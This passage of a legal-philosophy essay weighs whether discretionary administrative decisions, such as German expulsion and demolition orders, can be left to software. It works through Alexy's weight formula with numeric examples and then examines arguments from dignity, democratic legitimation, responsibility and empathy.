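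The first premise is therefore sound as a claim about lists. But Aristotle's chapter does not support the whole argument, because he reserves equity for cases that the general rule does not fit. A program that handled the usual cases and sent every unusual one to somebody with judgement would be consistent with his view. Such a program would have difficulty identifying the unusual cases, however, because it cannot flag a case on the basis of a fact that it has no way to receive.

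### Interests without a common measure

The second premise is about comparing reasons once they are all known. In a lecture on automation, later printed in *Reform und Beratung* (Luhmann, 2020), Luhmann used baskets of fruit to illustrate the difficulty. Offered four oranges or five of the same size and quality, people quickly take the five. But they hesitate if one basket holds 3 bananas, 5 oranges and 6 apples, and the other 7 bananas, 3 oranges and 2 apples. They can force a value judgement, for instance that they love bananas above everything, or ask for the prices and calculate.

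Family life and public safety have no prices by which to compare them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose an official finds that neither letting the man stay nor expelling him with a five-year ban on return is the better decision. If the two options were exactly equal, shortening the ban by a week would make expulsion the better one. It seems absurd that a week should settle the matter, so the options are probably not equal.

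Ríos Carrillo's *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* discusses the legal version of this worry as the "problem of comparability". If conflicts between constitutional principles are cases of this kind, courts and authorities may be unable to balance them.

Another philosopher, Ruth Chang, argues that two things can be compared even if they share no common unit. Mozart was more creative than a dreadful painter, although no unit of creativity covers both music and painting. Similarly, taking an infant from its only parent is worse than accepting a small risk of shoplifting. For close cases, Chang proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Two options on a par are comparable, although neither is better than the other and they are not equal.

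Chang's distinction refutes part of the second premise. Without a common measure there may be no calculation in the ordinary sense, but there can still be a right answer, and many cases are not close. In close cases, incommensurability gives little reason to require a human decision, because if no ranking of the two options exists, a human official cannot see one any more than a machine can.

Raz thinks that reason leaves such choices open and that people then simply choose. Chang adds that by committing to one of two options that are on a par, a person can gain a reason for it. This account is more attractive for a choice between two careers than for a decision in an immigration office, because an official may not expel a man as an act of personal commitment. Perhaps a human should still make the open choice on behalf of the public, but the reason would then be the human's authority and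 responsibility, not a better understanding of the interests.

### Rules that need another rule

The third premise comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he describes judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. If someone added a second rule for doing this correctly, they would need judgement to apply that rule too, and the same would be true of a third. Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot acquire through instruction. A doctor, a judge or a politician may know many excellent rules and still make mistakes when applying them.

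The demolition case is a simple example. The authority may order removal only if there is no other way to make the situation lawful. A guideline might count partial removal as another way if the remaining building is usable, but an official then has to decide whether a house is usable without its kitchen. A second guideline could require cooking facilities, and the official would have to decide whether the owner's camping stove in the shed counts.

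Kant's regress is a good argument that rules can never be enough by themselves, but it has less force against machines than it first appears to. A program does not need a rule for applying its rules, because the processor executes the next instruction without one. This determines what the program does, but not whether the result is correct. People still need judgement to write the program and to turn the facts into inputs. For example, someone has to decide whether to tick "lives with child" for a father who sleeps at the family home four nights a week.

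Kant also thought that examples sharpen judgement. A learning system acquires its behaviour mainly from examples, not from explicit rules. An argument about explicit rules therefore cannot show that such a system lacks judgement, although learning from examples does not prove that it has judgement either.

### Alexy's weight formula

The legal philosopher Robert Alexy developed the most precise objection to the view that weighing cannot be calculated. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) responds to two sceptics. Jürgen Habermas had written that weighing lacks rational standards and therefore happens "arbitrarily or unreflectively", and Bernhard Schlink thought that it ultimately rests on subjective evaluations. Alexy replies that weighing has a formal structure, just as applying a rule does.

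He starts with what he calls the Law of Balancing. The more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A second law concerns knowledge: the more heavily a measure interferes with a constitutional right, the more certain its factual basis must be. Alexy combines the two in one quotient:

**Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)**

The letter *i* stands for the principle with which the measure interferes, and *j* for the principle that the measure serves.

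| Symbol | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Iᵢ | How severely the measure interferes with the first principle | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Iⱼ | How severely the second principle would suffer without the measure | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Wᵢ, Wⱼ | The abstract weight of each principle, apart from any particular case | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Rᵢ, Rⱼ | The reliability of the factual assumptions on each side | Reliable 1, plausible ½, not evidently false ¼ |
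| Wᵢ,ⱼ | The weight of the first principle relative to the second in this case | Above 1, the first prevails; below 1, the second prevails; at 1, there is a stalemate |

Many constitutional principles have the same abstract weight, and when two such principles conflict, their abstract weights cancel out. But life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.

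The values double from one grade to the next because, in Alexy's view, a right gains strength disproportionately as the interference becomes more severe. He illustrates this with life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street. On a finer nine-grade scale running from 1 to 256, the quotient for this case is 256. Numbering the grades from 1 to 9 and subtracting would give only 8.

Alexy also has an answer to the problem of incommensurability. He argues that weighing requires only a shared point of view and a rough scale. People compare how important each thing is from the point of view of the constitution, so they do not need to compare a prison term directly with a cigar stub, or family life with public safety. Even when they disagree about importance, they are answering the same question.

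Alexy's best example is a case against the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court awarded the officer DM 12,000 in damages, and the magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The judges treated the damages as a serious interference with freedom of expression. They considered the first insult a moderate injury at most, because the magazine gave many people humorous "born" names in the same feature. In Alexy's numbers, free speech then has a relative weight of at least 4/2 = 2, so the magazine won on this point. The judges rated the second insult one grade higher, as serious, because it humiliated a severely disabled man. The relative weight is then 4/4 = 1, and the court found no fault with the decision to put the officer's rights first, so the magazine had to pay damages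 only for the second insult.

### The expulsion case in numbers

The same calculation applies to the foreign national who has committed a serious offence and helps bring up his child. Let *i* be the family life of the man and his child, and *j* the protection of the public.

Suppose the official first rates the harm to the family as moderate (Iᵢ = 2). The child lives mainly with the mother and could visit the father in the holidays. The official rates the harm that the public would face without expulsion as serious (Iⱼ = 4), because the man committed a violent robbery. Family life and public safety receive the same abstract weight (Wᵢ = Wⱼ = 2). The separation is certain to happen (Rᵢ = 1), and the official also considers the forecast of further violence reliable (Rⱼ = 1), since the man has reoffended twice in the same way. The result is:

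(2 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 2 × 1) = 4/8 = 0.5

The public interest prevails, so the authority must expel him.

Then a letter arrives from the child's doctor. The child has a chronic illness, the father takes her to most of her appointments, and she could not travel to see him. The official changes the harm to the family from moderate to serious. Nothing else changes:

(4 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 2 × 1) = 8/8 = 1

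In Alexy's theory, a stalemate means that balancing does not determine a result and leaves discretion. But § 53 allows expulsion only if the public interest prevails, and it does not prevail when the weights are equal, so the man may stay. Changing one grade has reversed the decision, although the formula's output has only changed from a clear result to a tie.

The forecast matters as much as the harm to the family. If an expert considers further violence only plausible, Rⱼ falls to ½, which halves the weight of the public side.

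| Harm to the family | Forecast of further violence | Calculation | Result | Decision under § 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Reliable | 4/8 | 0.5 | Expulsion |
| Serious | Reliable | 8/8 | 1 | No expulsion |
| Moderate | Plausible | 4/4 | 1 | No expulsion |
| Serious | Plausible | 8/4 | 2 | No expulsion |

An authority cannot take the grades directly from the catalogues in the Residence Act, because these can rank the interests on both sides as "particularly serious". If a program used these labels as the values for Iᵢ and Iⱼ, and everything else was equal, every such case would be a tie and the program would never expel the man.

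Alexy's nine-grade scale can break some of these ties by dividing each grade into three. The harm to the family might be in the middle of the serious range, with a value of 128, and the danger to the public at the bottom, with a value of 64. But whoever decides must then be able to tell a middling serious harm from a lesser one. Alexy thinks such refinement has a limit, because a third division would produce categories like "seriously slightly moderate", which nobody can understand, let alone justify.

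### What the formula takes as given

The arithmetic in these examples is trivial. The only difficult step comes earlier, when someone decides that a child's illness turns a moderate harm into a serious one. Alexy likewise holds that the formula's real premises are "not numbers but judgments" about interference, abstract weight and reliability. He rejects measuring these on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and uses numbers only to illustrate how the judgements fit together. The formula does not directly help to justify the judgements themselves.

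The formula is still useful because an official who fills in its six values has to reveal which of them decided the case, and a court or the man's lawyer can then attack that value. It can also bring out assumptions that a court did not state. In its decision on cannabis, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban although it considered the legislature's factual assumptions merely "maintainable", which gives Rⱼ a value of ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the public side could therefore reach no more than 4 × ½ = 2. Alexy infers that the court cannot have regarded the interference with liberty as more than moderate, because otherwise the quotient would have exceeded 1 and the ban would have been unconstitutional.

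The choice of scale is a more awkward problem. *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article by the legal scholar Niels Petersen, discusses whether Alexy's three grades are closer to an ordinal scale, which only ranks things, or to a cardinal one, which also fixes the distances between them. As long as the formula contains only Iᵢ and Iⱼ, a ranking is enough, because serious outweighs moderate whatever numbers stand for them. But once someone multiplies the grades by a reliability of ½, the distances matter.

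In the third row of the table, the harm to the family is moderate, the danger to the public is serious and the forecast is merely plausible. The equal abstract weights cancel out. With Alexy's values of 1, 2 and 4 for the three grades, the result is 2/(4 × ½) = 1, a tie. With values of 1, 2 and 3, it is 2/(3 × ½) = 1.33, and the family prevails. On the nine-grade scale, using the middle of the moderate and serious ranges and the same reliability scale, it is 16/(128 × ½) = 0.25, and the man has to leave. The official's assessment in words is the same each time. Alexy also allows for a finer reliability scale, which would change the result again.

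This is harmless if the numbers only illustrate a judgement someone has already made. But it would matter a great deal if an authority built the formula into software, because the programmer's choice of scale, which no statute prescribes, could then determine whether a family stays together.

The number of interests creates a similar difficulty. Alexy's basic formula covers two principles and needs extending for more, but an expulsion affects the father, the child, any partner and the public interest in order. The simplest extension would add up the values on each side. If the father's and the child's interests in family life are both serious and count separately, they outweigh a serious danger to the public by 8 to 4. If they count as one shared interest, the result is a tie. The formula does not determine which way to count them.

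The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott raises a more basic objection in *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014). He accepts that the interests in human rights cases are often incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured against each other on a common scale. If he is right, calling two interests "serious" does not make them measurable, because the label only states a conclusion about how much each matters. But Endicott does not infer that judges should stop deciding such cases. Somebody has to decide them, and a decision can be reasonable even if the reasons do not compel it.

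There is also a practical danger that officials will assess interests by what they can count. Solove and Matsumi (2024) write in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that automation shifts decisions "toward quantifiable data and away from qualitative elements", which can bring benefits as well as problems. In an expulsion case, the length of the prison sentence is easy to enter into a computer, but a four-year-old's dependence on her father is harder to record, and someone in a hurry might enter the number of nights he spends at home instead.

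Alexy's formula therefore weakens the second premise. It shows that weighing can have a structure that other people can check, so the lack of a common unit does not make weighing arbitrary. The formula does not remove the need for judgement, because a program that contains only the formula cannot weigh anything until someone or something provides the grades.

### From judgement to human judgement

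None of this yet shows that a human has to provide them. The premises support the claim that no program can weigh justly in every case if its designers wrote down the relevant considerations and their weights in advance. The claim that no machine can do so is much stronger.

A language model also runs on fixed code, and its parameters normally stay the same from one case to the next, but nobody has given it a list of the reasons for and against expulsion. It can process a whole file, including the doctor's letter that no form has a field for, and it can suggest a grade for the harm to the family and give reasons. Tests are needed to establish whether its grades are any good, since this cannot be inferred from the first three premises.

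The same ambiguity affects Martini and Nink's argument about the "overriding public interest". The title of their article, *Subsumtionsautomaten ante portas?* (roughly "Subsumption machines at the gates?"), refers to imaginary devices that apply rules to facts mechanically. Kant and Aristotle give good reasons to think that such a device could not handle an open term like "overriding public interest". According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, the underlying thought is that such complex legal considerations have no digital representation. This is plausible if it means that nobody can translate them into explicit rules, but much less plausible for a language model, which works with ordinary language.

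Luhmann doubted as early as 1966 that a list of human advantages would last. *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966* (2023) translates a passage in which he mentions work in Pittsburgh on programs for poorly defined problems. These programs were meant to imitate human methods and perhaps surpass them. He adds that whenever advocates of human beings state their reasons precisely, they "create the basis" for new, equivalent machine programs. For example, if someone objects that a program overlooks the child's illness, a programmer can add the illness as a factor.

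This reply is clever, but it does not work against every reason, because a precise account of why a task is impossible need not help anyone perform it. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Kant's regress likewise gives a precise reason for thinking that rules are not enough, without supplying the missing rule. But Luhmann's reply does work against claims that machines cannot do some particular thing that officials do, so it is a considerable risk to base a permanent legal rule on such a claim.

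The computer scientist Reuben Binns defends the missing premise more directly in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), arguing that individual justice "can only be meaningfully served through human judgment". By individual justice he means that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns 2019) links this idea to Aristotle and to the German concept of *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the individual case. A statistical model gives everybody with the same recorded features the same result, because it treats them like earlier people who had those features, but a human can look for further information and consider a line of reasoning that the model's designers did not provide for.

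In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly contrasts predictive algorithms, which derive their authority from insights about populations, with the law, which has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

The point about recorded features is strong against a risk score with 12 fields. If 200 men have the same entries in those fields, such as age, sentence and number of previous convictions, they all get the same score, however different their families are. The point is much weaker when the input is the entire file, because two men then have the same features only if their files are identical, in which case a human official should treat them alike as well.

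The objection that generalising is unjust in itself would also apply to human decisions. An official who thinks that a four-year-old will suffer when her father leaves relies on what is known about other children. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even decisions that seem entirely individual rest on generalisations.

A more reasonable demand is that whoever decides must be able to recognise when a generalisation should not be applied to the case. People can do this, though not all of them do. A learning system may well be worst at this in cases unlike anything in its training data, which are the cases where Aristotle's equity should apply. This weakness in performance is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish that only humans can judge. Binns himself warns that authorities may apply human judgement unevenly,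 so that some people receive individual justice and others do not.

Another version of the missing premise, which does not depend on performance, is that to judge is to understand what is at stake, and a machine that has never loved a child only arranges words about family life. Many people find this convincing, but it does not explain why the justice of a decision should depend on the decision-maker's experience. Officials without children decide expulsion cases, and nobody considers their decisions unjust for that reason. One could reply that these officials can at least imagine losing a child. But imagination seems valuable here mainly because it helps an official notice facts and weigh them correctly, so the argument again depends on performance.

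A better argument for this view is that the reasons for a discretionary decision matter as well as the result, so well-written grounds are not enough if something else led to the decision. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph about the child's welfare that does not reflect how it reached its answer. This is a real problem, although officials also sometimes decide first and find their reasons afterwards.

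Some statements about humans and machines concern rank rather than ability. Article 12 of Bremen's 1947 constitution declares that "Man outranks technology and machines". Spreen quotes a remark from Luhmann's study about the idea that machine-like social systems "would insult the greatness of human beings". Neither statement implies that a machine would weigh the interests of the father and the public badly. They are closer to arguments from dignity and responsibility, which would still apply even if the machine weighed those interests perfectly.

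## The argument that a person must answer for the decision

Many lawyers would object to letting a machine issue expulsion orders even if it weighed the interests perfectly in every case, taking account of the doctor's letter and correctly judging how serious the harm to the child would be. Their reasons concern how a state may treat the people it governs and who has the right to govern them.

Any reason for requiring a human to decide has to be consistent with the decisions that German law already leaves to programs. For example, a broadcaster can send a payment notice for the broadcasting contribution without any official acting. A reason that requires a human for every official decision would also rule out those notices, so it cannot explain why the law allows them but does not allow a program to order a demolition.

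### Dignity and the object formula

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig drew on Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means to propose what lawyers now call the object formula (*Objektformel*). Under this formula, the state violates dignity if it degrades someone to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted this formula. Huq cites the court's 2006 judgment on a provision that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane. The court struck it down because the state would have treated the people on board as objects and deprived them of their rights.

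A woman who applies for housing benefit and receives a refusal from a program four seconds later may feel that the state has treated her like an object, but it is less clear that this breaches Article 1. In a 1970 judgment on telephone surveillance, the court observed that people are often mere objects of the law, since they must obey it whatever their interests. The majority held that treatment breaches dignity only if it expresses contempt for a person's worth. Three judges dissented, arguing that the state may not treat anyone "impersonally", like a thing, even with good intentions.

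An automated refusal would probably pass the majority's test, at least if the applicant can challenge it in court. The passengers on the plane would have had no chance to go to court. The dissenters' test is harder to pass, but many letters written by human officials would fail it too.

A more promising version of the argument starts from the right to be heard. In 1959 the court held that a person should be able to speak before a judicial decision and influence the result, rather than being merely the object of the decision. This matters most where the result depends on the person's life. A father facing expulsion can say much that may count in his favour, whereas someone who owes the broadcasting contribution can say little except that a flatmate already pays. But a machine that weighed the interests perfectly would take everything the father said into account, so he would influence the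 result and would lack only a human listener.

Huq doubts that this absence injures anyone's dignity. He is wary of the word, because a 2011 survey found that the justices of the US Supreme Court used it in five different senses. He also challenges the assumption that a human decision-maker shows a person more respect than a machine does. In a mass procedure such as welfare, claimants must let a powerful stranger examine their failings, often in a hurry. The stranger may come to dislike them, and other people may learn of those failings. A machine has no contempt for claimants, and Huq points to Woebot, an automated therapist that users find easier to talk to because they do not feel judged.

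These examples involve shame, which is not the main harm in an expulsion. The father probably minds being unable to make anybody listen more than he minds being judged. Letting people choose would also be a simple way to respect both preferences. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation does roughly this by letting people opt out of automated decisions. Huq replies that a demand for human contact that does not change the result is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that the next generation may not share it.

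The more serious difficulty is that the dignity argument covers too much. German courts do not balance dignity against other interests, so if automation violated it, no saving of time or money could justify a computerised tax assessment. Parliament could not permit such assessments by amending the constitution either, because Article 79 protects the principle of Article 1 from amendment. Defenders can avoid this by limiting the argument to decisions that depend on a person's own circumstances. That limit works quite well for decisions that involve weighing interests. But the narrower argument requires only that those circumstances be taken into account, and they would be if a perfect machine made the decision.

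Article 12 of Bremen's constitution ranks human beings above technology and machines, but it does not assign any particular decision to an official. Its second paragraph lets the legislature restrict or prohibit technical devices to protect human personality and community life, which leaves the choice to parliament. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect the article with the voluntary use of electronic procedures. Under the federal E-Government Act, for instance, authorities must "also" offer digital access, so the older routes stay open. Despite Article 12, Bremen's residents can receive payment notices that no official has seen, because the state has joined the others in the broadcasting treaty.

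### The chain from the voters to the official

Under Article 20 of the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court infers that an unbroken chain of legitimation must connect the people with whoever exercises that authority. Voters elect a parliament, the parliament elects a head of government, and ministers take office. The ministers or their subordinates then appoint the official who signs the expulsion order, whereas a machine that makes this decision is neither elected nor appointed.

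The chain has a personal element, consisting of these appointments, and a substantive element, consisting of the statutes that parliament passes and the instructions that ministers give. The court asks whether the two together provide enough legitimation, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other.

The requirement also constrains human decision-makers. In 1995 the court objected to a law in Schleswig-Holstein that gave arbitration boards the last word on many matters concerning public employees, because too many board members owed their seats to the staff side rather than to anyone answerable to parliament. The members were good at resolving disputes, but that did not remove the objection, and a machine's skill at weighing interests would not remove it either.

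This argument can explain why a program may issue some decisions and not others. The statute fixes almost everything in a contribution notice, so the substantive strand provides nearly all the legitimacy, and it matters little that no appointed person took part. In a demolition case, the statute leaves the choice open, and the remaining legitimacy comes from the official's appointment and duty to a superior who answers to a minister. If no official takes part there, both strands are weak.

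The natural objection is that a human approves the program. The head of the building authority and the minister who orders the software were both appointed to office. A rule-based program may strengthen the chain, because it always executes its instructions. A minister cannot know how 500 officials will treat illegal houses this week, but she can read the program's rules or have someone explain them.

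The strength of this answer depends on whether the people who approve a system can foresee what it will decide. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, a paper on fully automated administrative acts, point out that self-learning systems can reach unexpected results, which people find much harder to retrace afterwards. Approving such a system is more like appointing an official than issuing a rule, because the minister trusts the system to decide cases that she has not settled in advance.

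One could reply that parliament may trust whomever it likes, including a machine. Ludwigs and Velling explain that in German law an ordinance or by-law is enough to permit the automation of minor decisions, but parliament must pass a statute if the decisions are essential to the exercise of fundamental rights. A statute that named a particular system for expulsion cases, required the ministry to test it and let the minister instruct it or switch it off would do much to repair the chain of democratic legitimation. Personal legitimation would still be an awkward fit, because the court developed it for people who hold an office. The court seems unlikely to accept a vote on software as a substitute, though it is not impossible.

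Programs can also weaken the substantive strand by delaying the application of new law. When the law changes, an authority can tell its officials to apply the new version immediately, but someone must first rewrite the program. Ludwigs and Velling expect this to take considerable time for complex software. They see this as one reason why § 35a leaves the decision to automate to the lawmaker, who must be willing to accept the delay. The delay might be shorter with a language model, since a ministry could give it a new instruction in ordinary German.

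The chain also concerns how power is distributed. If one system decides every expulsion case, whoever configures it has more influence than any immigration official had. Huq grants that the people who make the final decisions can limit the power of those at the top, because they can work with a law that leaves some goals open, while a machine-learning tool needs its goals fully specified. He does not think this requires a right to a human decision, since a legal system can place such a check elsewhere. In Germany the courts are an obvious place for it, but they do not fully review discretionary decisions, where the check would matter most.

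Legitimation therefore gives a reason for a human to decide when interests must be weighed, one that does not apply to every payment notice. The argument does not fit the wording of § 35a perfectly, however. Parliament has left the result of an expulsion case as open as that of a demolition case, although the law classifies expulsion as a bound decision. Anyone who relies on the chain of legitimation should want a human to decide expulsion cases too, even though § 35a's exclusion of discretion does not require it.

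### Whether an administrative act needs someone's intention

In the 1950s, when German authorities began to use large computers for mass procedures, lawyers asked whether a machine could issue an administrative act. According to Ludwigs and Velling, Karl Zeidler laid the foundation for the sceptical view in 1959. An administrative act is a sovereign measure, and on this view a measure requires a human act of will. Hans Peter Bull answered in 1964 that the responsible officials exercise their will when they decide to hand the procedure over to the machine, and that the authority can be held to everything that follows. Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing, and the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia reached the same result in 2021. An Austrian ruling held that no individual's act of will is needed.

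The dispute still has some practical relevance. When Ludwigs and Velling wrote in 2023, neither Bremen nor Thuringia had an equivalent of § 35a. Whether full automation was permissible in those two states seemed at first sight to depend on whether Zeidler or Bull was right. But Ludwigs and Velling think EU data protection law settles the matter for most new procedures, because it requires a specific legal permission.

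Bull's answer explains how an authority can issue an act that nobody intended individually, but not how it can make a choice that nobody made. The finance committee of the Bundestag drew this distinction in 2016. In a sentence of its report on § 35a quoted by Ludwigs and Velling, the committee wrote that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both require a human act of will. It applied the same idea to social benefits. Although § 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code does not mention discretion, the committee explained that an official must be involved when a decision is discretionary.

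On this view, nobody else has to decide that a contribution notice should be issued, because parliament has already decided it. But when a building authority "may" order demolition, parliament has decided only that somebody should choose. The argument therefore distinguishes decisions that require weighing interests from routine ones, at least where the weighing is part of a power to choose.

Deemed approval under § 42a VwVfG is the hardest counterexample, because the section covers discretionary decisions as well as bound ones. A permit that called for discretion can therefore take effect because nobody got to the file in time, and the applicant can rely on it as on any other permit.

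Those who hold that a decision requires an act of will can reply that this is a fiction, as the German term *Genehmigungsfiktion* indicates. The law treats the permit as if someone had granted it, which makes sense only if a person normally grants permits. The fiction also favours the applicant. German law has no comparable fiction that imposes a burden. For example, a person is not deemed expelled when the immigration office fails to reply for three months.

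The reply defends the concept but does little to defend the argument. If parliament can attach the effects of a decision to an authority's silence, it can also attach them to a program's output, which at least relates to the case. The distinction between permits and burdens is a better point, although a deemed building permit can also burden neighbours. It suggests that the real concern is the use of power against someone without a responsible person behind it, and that intention is only a rough sign that such a person exists.

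Ludwigs and Velling explain the committee's sentence differently. They think it reflects the insight that fully automated systems, "at least so far", cannot achieve justice in the individual case. If they are right, the reference to an act of will is about how well a system performs, and the objection would not apply to a machine that weighed the interests perfectly.

### Someone to hold responsible

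Even if a decision does not require an act of will, the idea of responsibility still applies. Under Article 33 of the Basic Law, civil servants are as a rule entrusted with the permanent exercise of sovereign powers, and § 36 of the Civil Servants' Status Act makes them personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. A civil servant who doubts that an instruction is lawful must tell her superior, and then the next superior up. If they confirm the instruction, she must normally carry it out, unless doing so would be a crime or violate human dignity. An official who is told to expel every man on a list therefore has a duty to object and, in the worst case, to refuse.

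Designers can build a program that flags suspicious instructions, but the program risks nothing, whereas the official can lose her career for flagging one or for failing to. Her signature is valuable partly because that risk gives her a reason to look at the file again.

One can object that responsibility does not have to rest with whoever handles the individual case. If a faulty program sends out 3,000 unlawful orders, the citizens can sue the state, and the superiors can discipline the person who approved the program without testing it. That person may even be easier to identify than one careless caseworker among 40. German law also tends to treat the reasons for a decision as those of the authority. Under § 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, the authority may add to its reasons for a discretionary decision during the lawsuit, and the official who does so may not be the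 one who made the decision.

That is a good answer when the complaint is that something went wrong, but it is less satisfactory when the father asks why his daughter's illness did not outweigh his crime. In a bound decision with plain conditions, anyone at the authority can answer by pointing to the statute. When the authority has to weigh interests, the statute does not contain the answer, so someone has to be able to say that she considered the illness, thought the danger to the public more important and stands by that view. The person who approved the software can explain only why she expected it to decide well in general.

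Responsibility in this sense is a reason to involve a human in the weighing in particular. An official could adopt a machine's assessment as her own, so she need not do all the weighing alone, but she would have to hold that view herself and not merely sign it.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

Another argument that does not depend on how well a machine performs comes from American criminal law. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson 2019) argues that the person who judges should be someone who could in turn be judged, which it calls role-reversibility. It adds, only half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Its main example is the criminal jury. A juror who can imagine being in the defendant's place judges with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and the community that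 punishes a member is then governing itself.

The argument needs some adjustment for an immigration office. German judges must be German citizens, and most immigration officials are too. Citizens cannot be expelled, so the judges who review the decision about the father, and most officials who could make it, can never face expulsion from Germany themselves. If just decisions required role-reversibility in the strict sense, German expulsions would already fail that requirement.

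A looser version would require only that the official could suffer something similar, such as separation from a child. This version is easier to accept, but it makes reversibility depend on imagining a comparable loss. In tax law, reversibility is nearly perfect, because the officials who assess other people's income tax are subject to the same law. Yet Germany has automated tax assessment more than any other field, so reciprocity cannot explain the German rule.

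Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, attacks the principle more directly. He accepts that human judges ought to be subject to the laws they apply, but argues that this formal ideal serves substantive ends that people may be able to achieve differently under AI judges. One such end might be to prevent a ruling group from making harsh rules for everyone else. Although a machine belongs to no such group and gains nothing from harshness, the people who train it do belong to groups, so reversibility might have to apply to them.

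In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, also from 2023, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and "impossible, even in principle, to automate". They present this as a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better in every measurable respect.

A machine could certainly produce lenient results, so the claim must be that leniency is mercy only when someone who could have insisted on the full penalty chose not to. That is a plausible account of what "mercy" means. But Huq makes the strong objection that nobody is entitled to mercy by definition, so it is a poor basis for a right. Mercy also fits administrative law badly. An immigration official who spares the father because the illness outweighs the danger is applying § 53 of the Residence Act, and would break it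 by sparing him when the danger is greater. There is more room for mercy where the authority has discretion, but equal treatment still limits it.

### Empathy and the reserve of humanity

The Spanish administrative lawyer Juli Ponce Solé extends the argument from judges to officials. He calls for a "reserve of humanity" (*reserva de humanidad*), meaning that people should make discretionary decisions. *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales* (2024) argues that rule-based programs make discretion rigid because they tie the authority to instructions written in advance, while statistical systems lack empathy and cannot make abductive inferences. He also relies on the right to good administration, which includes a hearing, public participation and a statement of reasons.

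An abductive inference goes from a puzzling fact to the explanation that best accounts for it. For example, an official notices that a father missed six visits to his child, all in December, and wonders whether he works in a parcel depot. She asks him and learns that he does. A risk score would have recorded only the six missed visits. This is a real weakness of simple statistical systems, but it concerns their performance, and a language model can at least suggest the parcel depot. The objection therefore does not apply if we assume a machine that weighs the interests perfectly.

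Empathy may be different. If it is valuable because it helps an official notice what a separation would do to a child, it too is a matter of performance. But people often also want whoever causes them serious harm to be troubled by it. An official who takes a child's father away and sleeps badly afterwards seems to treat the family better than one who sleeps well, even if both signed the same order.

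Huq is not persuaded by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's worry that automated welfare systems lack empathy. He argues that giving officials more discretion will not make them more compassionate, and that those with prejudices will use it to act on them. He also argues that a central system is easier to correct than the habits of thousands of caseworkers. Some of the greatest acts of public compassion in the 20th century, he adds, such as Britain's National Health Service, did not depend on personal contact between an official and a person in need.

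The National Health Service is a well-chosen example, but it concerns how generous a system should be, while an expulsion decision concerns one family. Empathy matters more in an expulsion decision than in a tax assessment, so Ponce Solé's argument at least addresses the right decisions. Its weakness is that the law cannot require an official to feel empathy. A court can check whether she considered the child's distress, but it cannot annul the order because she felt nothing.

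### Huq's case against the right

Much of Huq's critique concerns how machine errors affect individuals. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. According to the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who tells the story, the error was discovered only because one conscientious person checked. It seems to follow that everyone should have access to such a person.

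Huq thinks this conclusion overlooks other people's cases. A human who reviews a machine's decisions can correct errors but can also introduce new ones. His main example is the US federal courts, where sentencing guidelines bound judges until 2005 much as a simple algorithm would. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and some studies also found wider racial disparities.

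Huq also thinks a right of appeal to a human would help the wrong people. Those who use it will often have money, education or confidence. He imagines a class of "Elizabeth Taylors", who persuade a human to grant claims that the machine rightly rejected. Correcting individual decisions also reduces the pressure to repair the system. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", backed by audits and better data.

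The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses Huq's approach and suggests that the public may one day call for AI decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He examines the motives for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". He wants the law to support human agency instead, with people involved before, after and above the automated process.

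This is a powerful argument against an individual right to call in a human afterwards, but a less powerful one against the German rule, which keeps the decision with an official from the start. Under § 35a, the homeowner who never complains gets an official just like the one who hires a lawyer, so Huq's point about who appeals does not apply. His remark that governments constantly act without giving reasons also describes American practice better than German, since § 39 VwVfG generally requires reasons for a discretionary decision. The sentencing figures should worry anyone who trusts human discretion. Different results do not in themselves prove error, as Huq acknowledges, but the racial disparities are much harder to defend.

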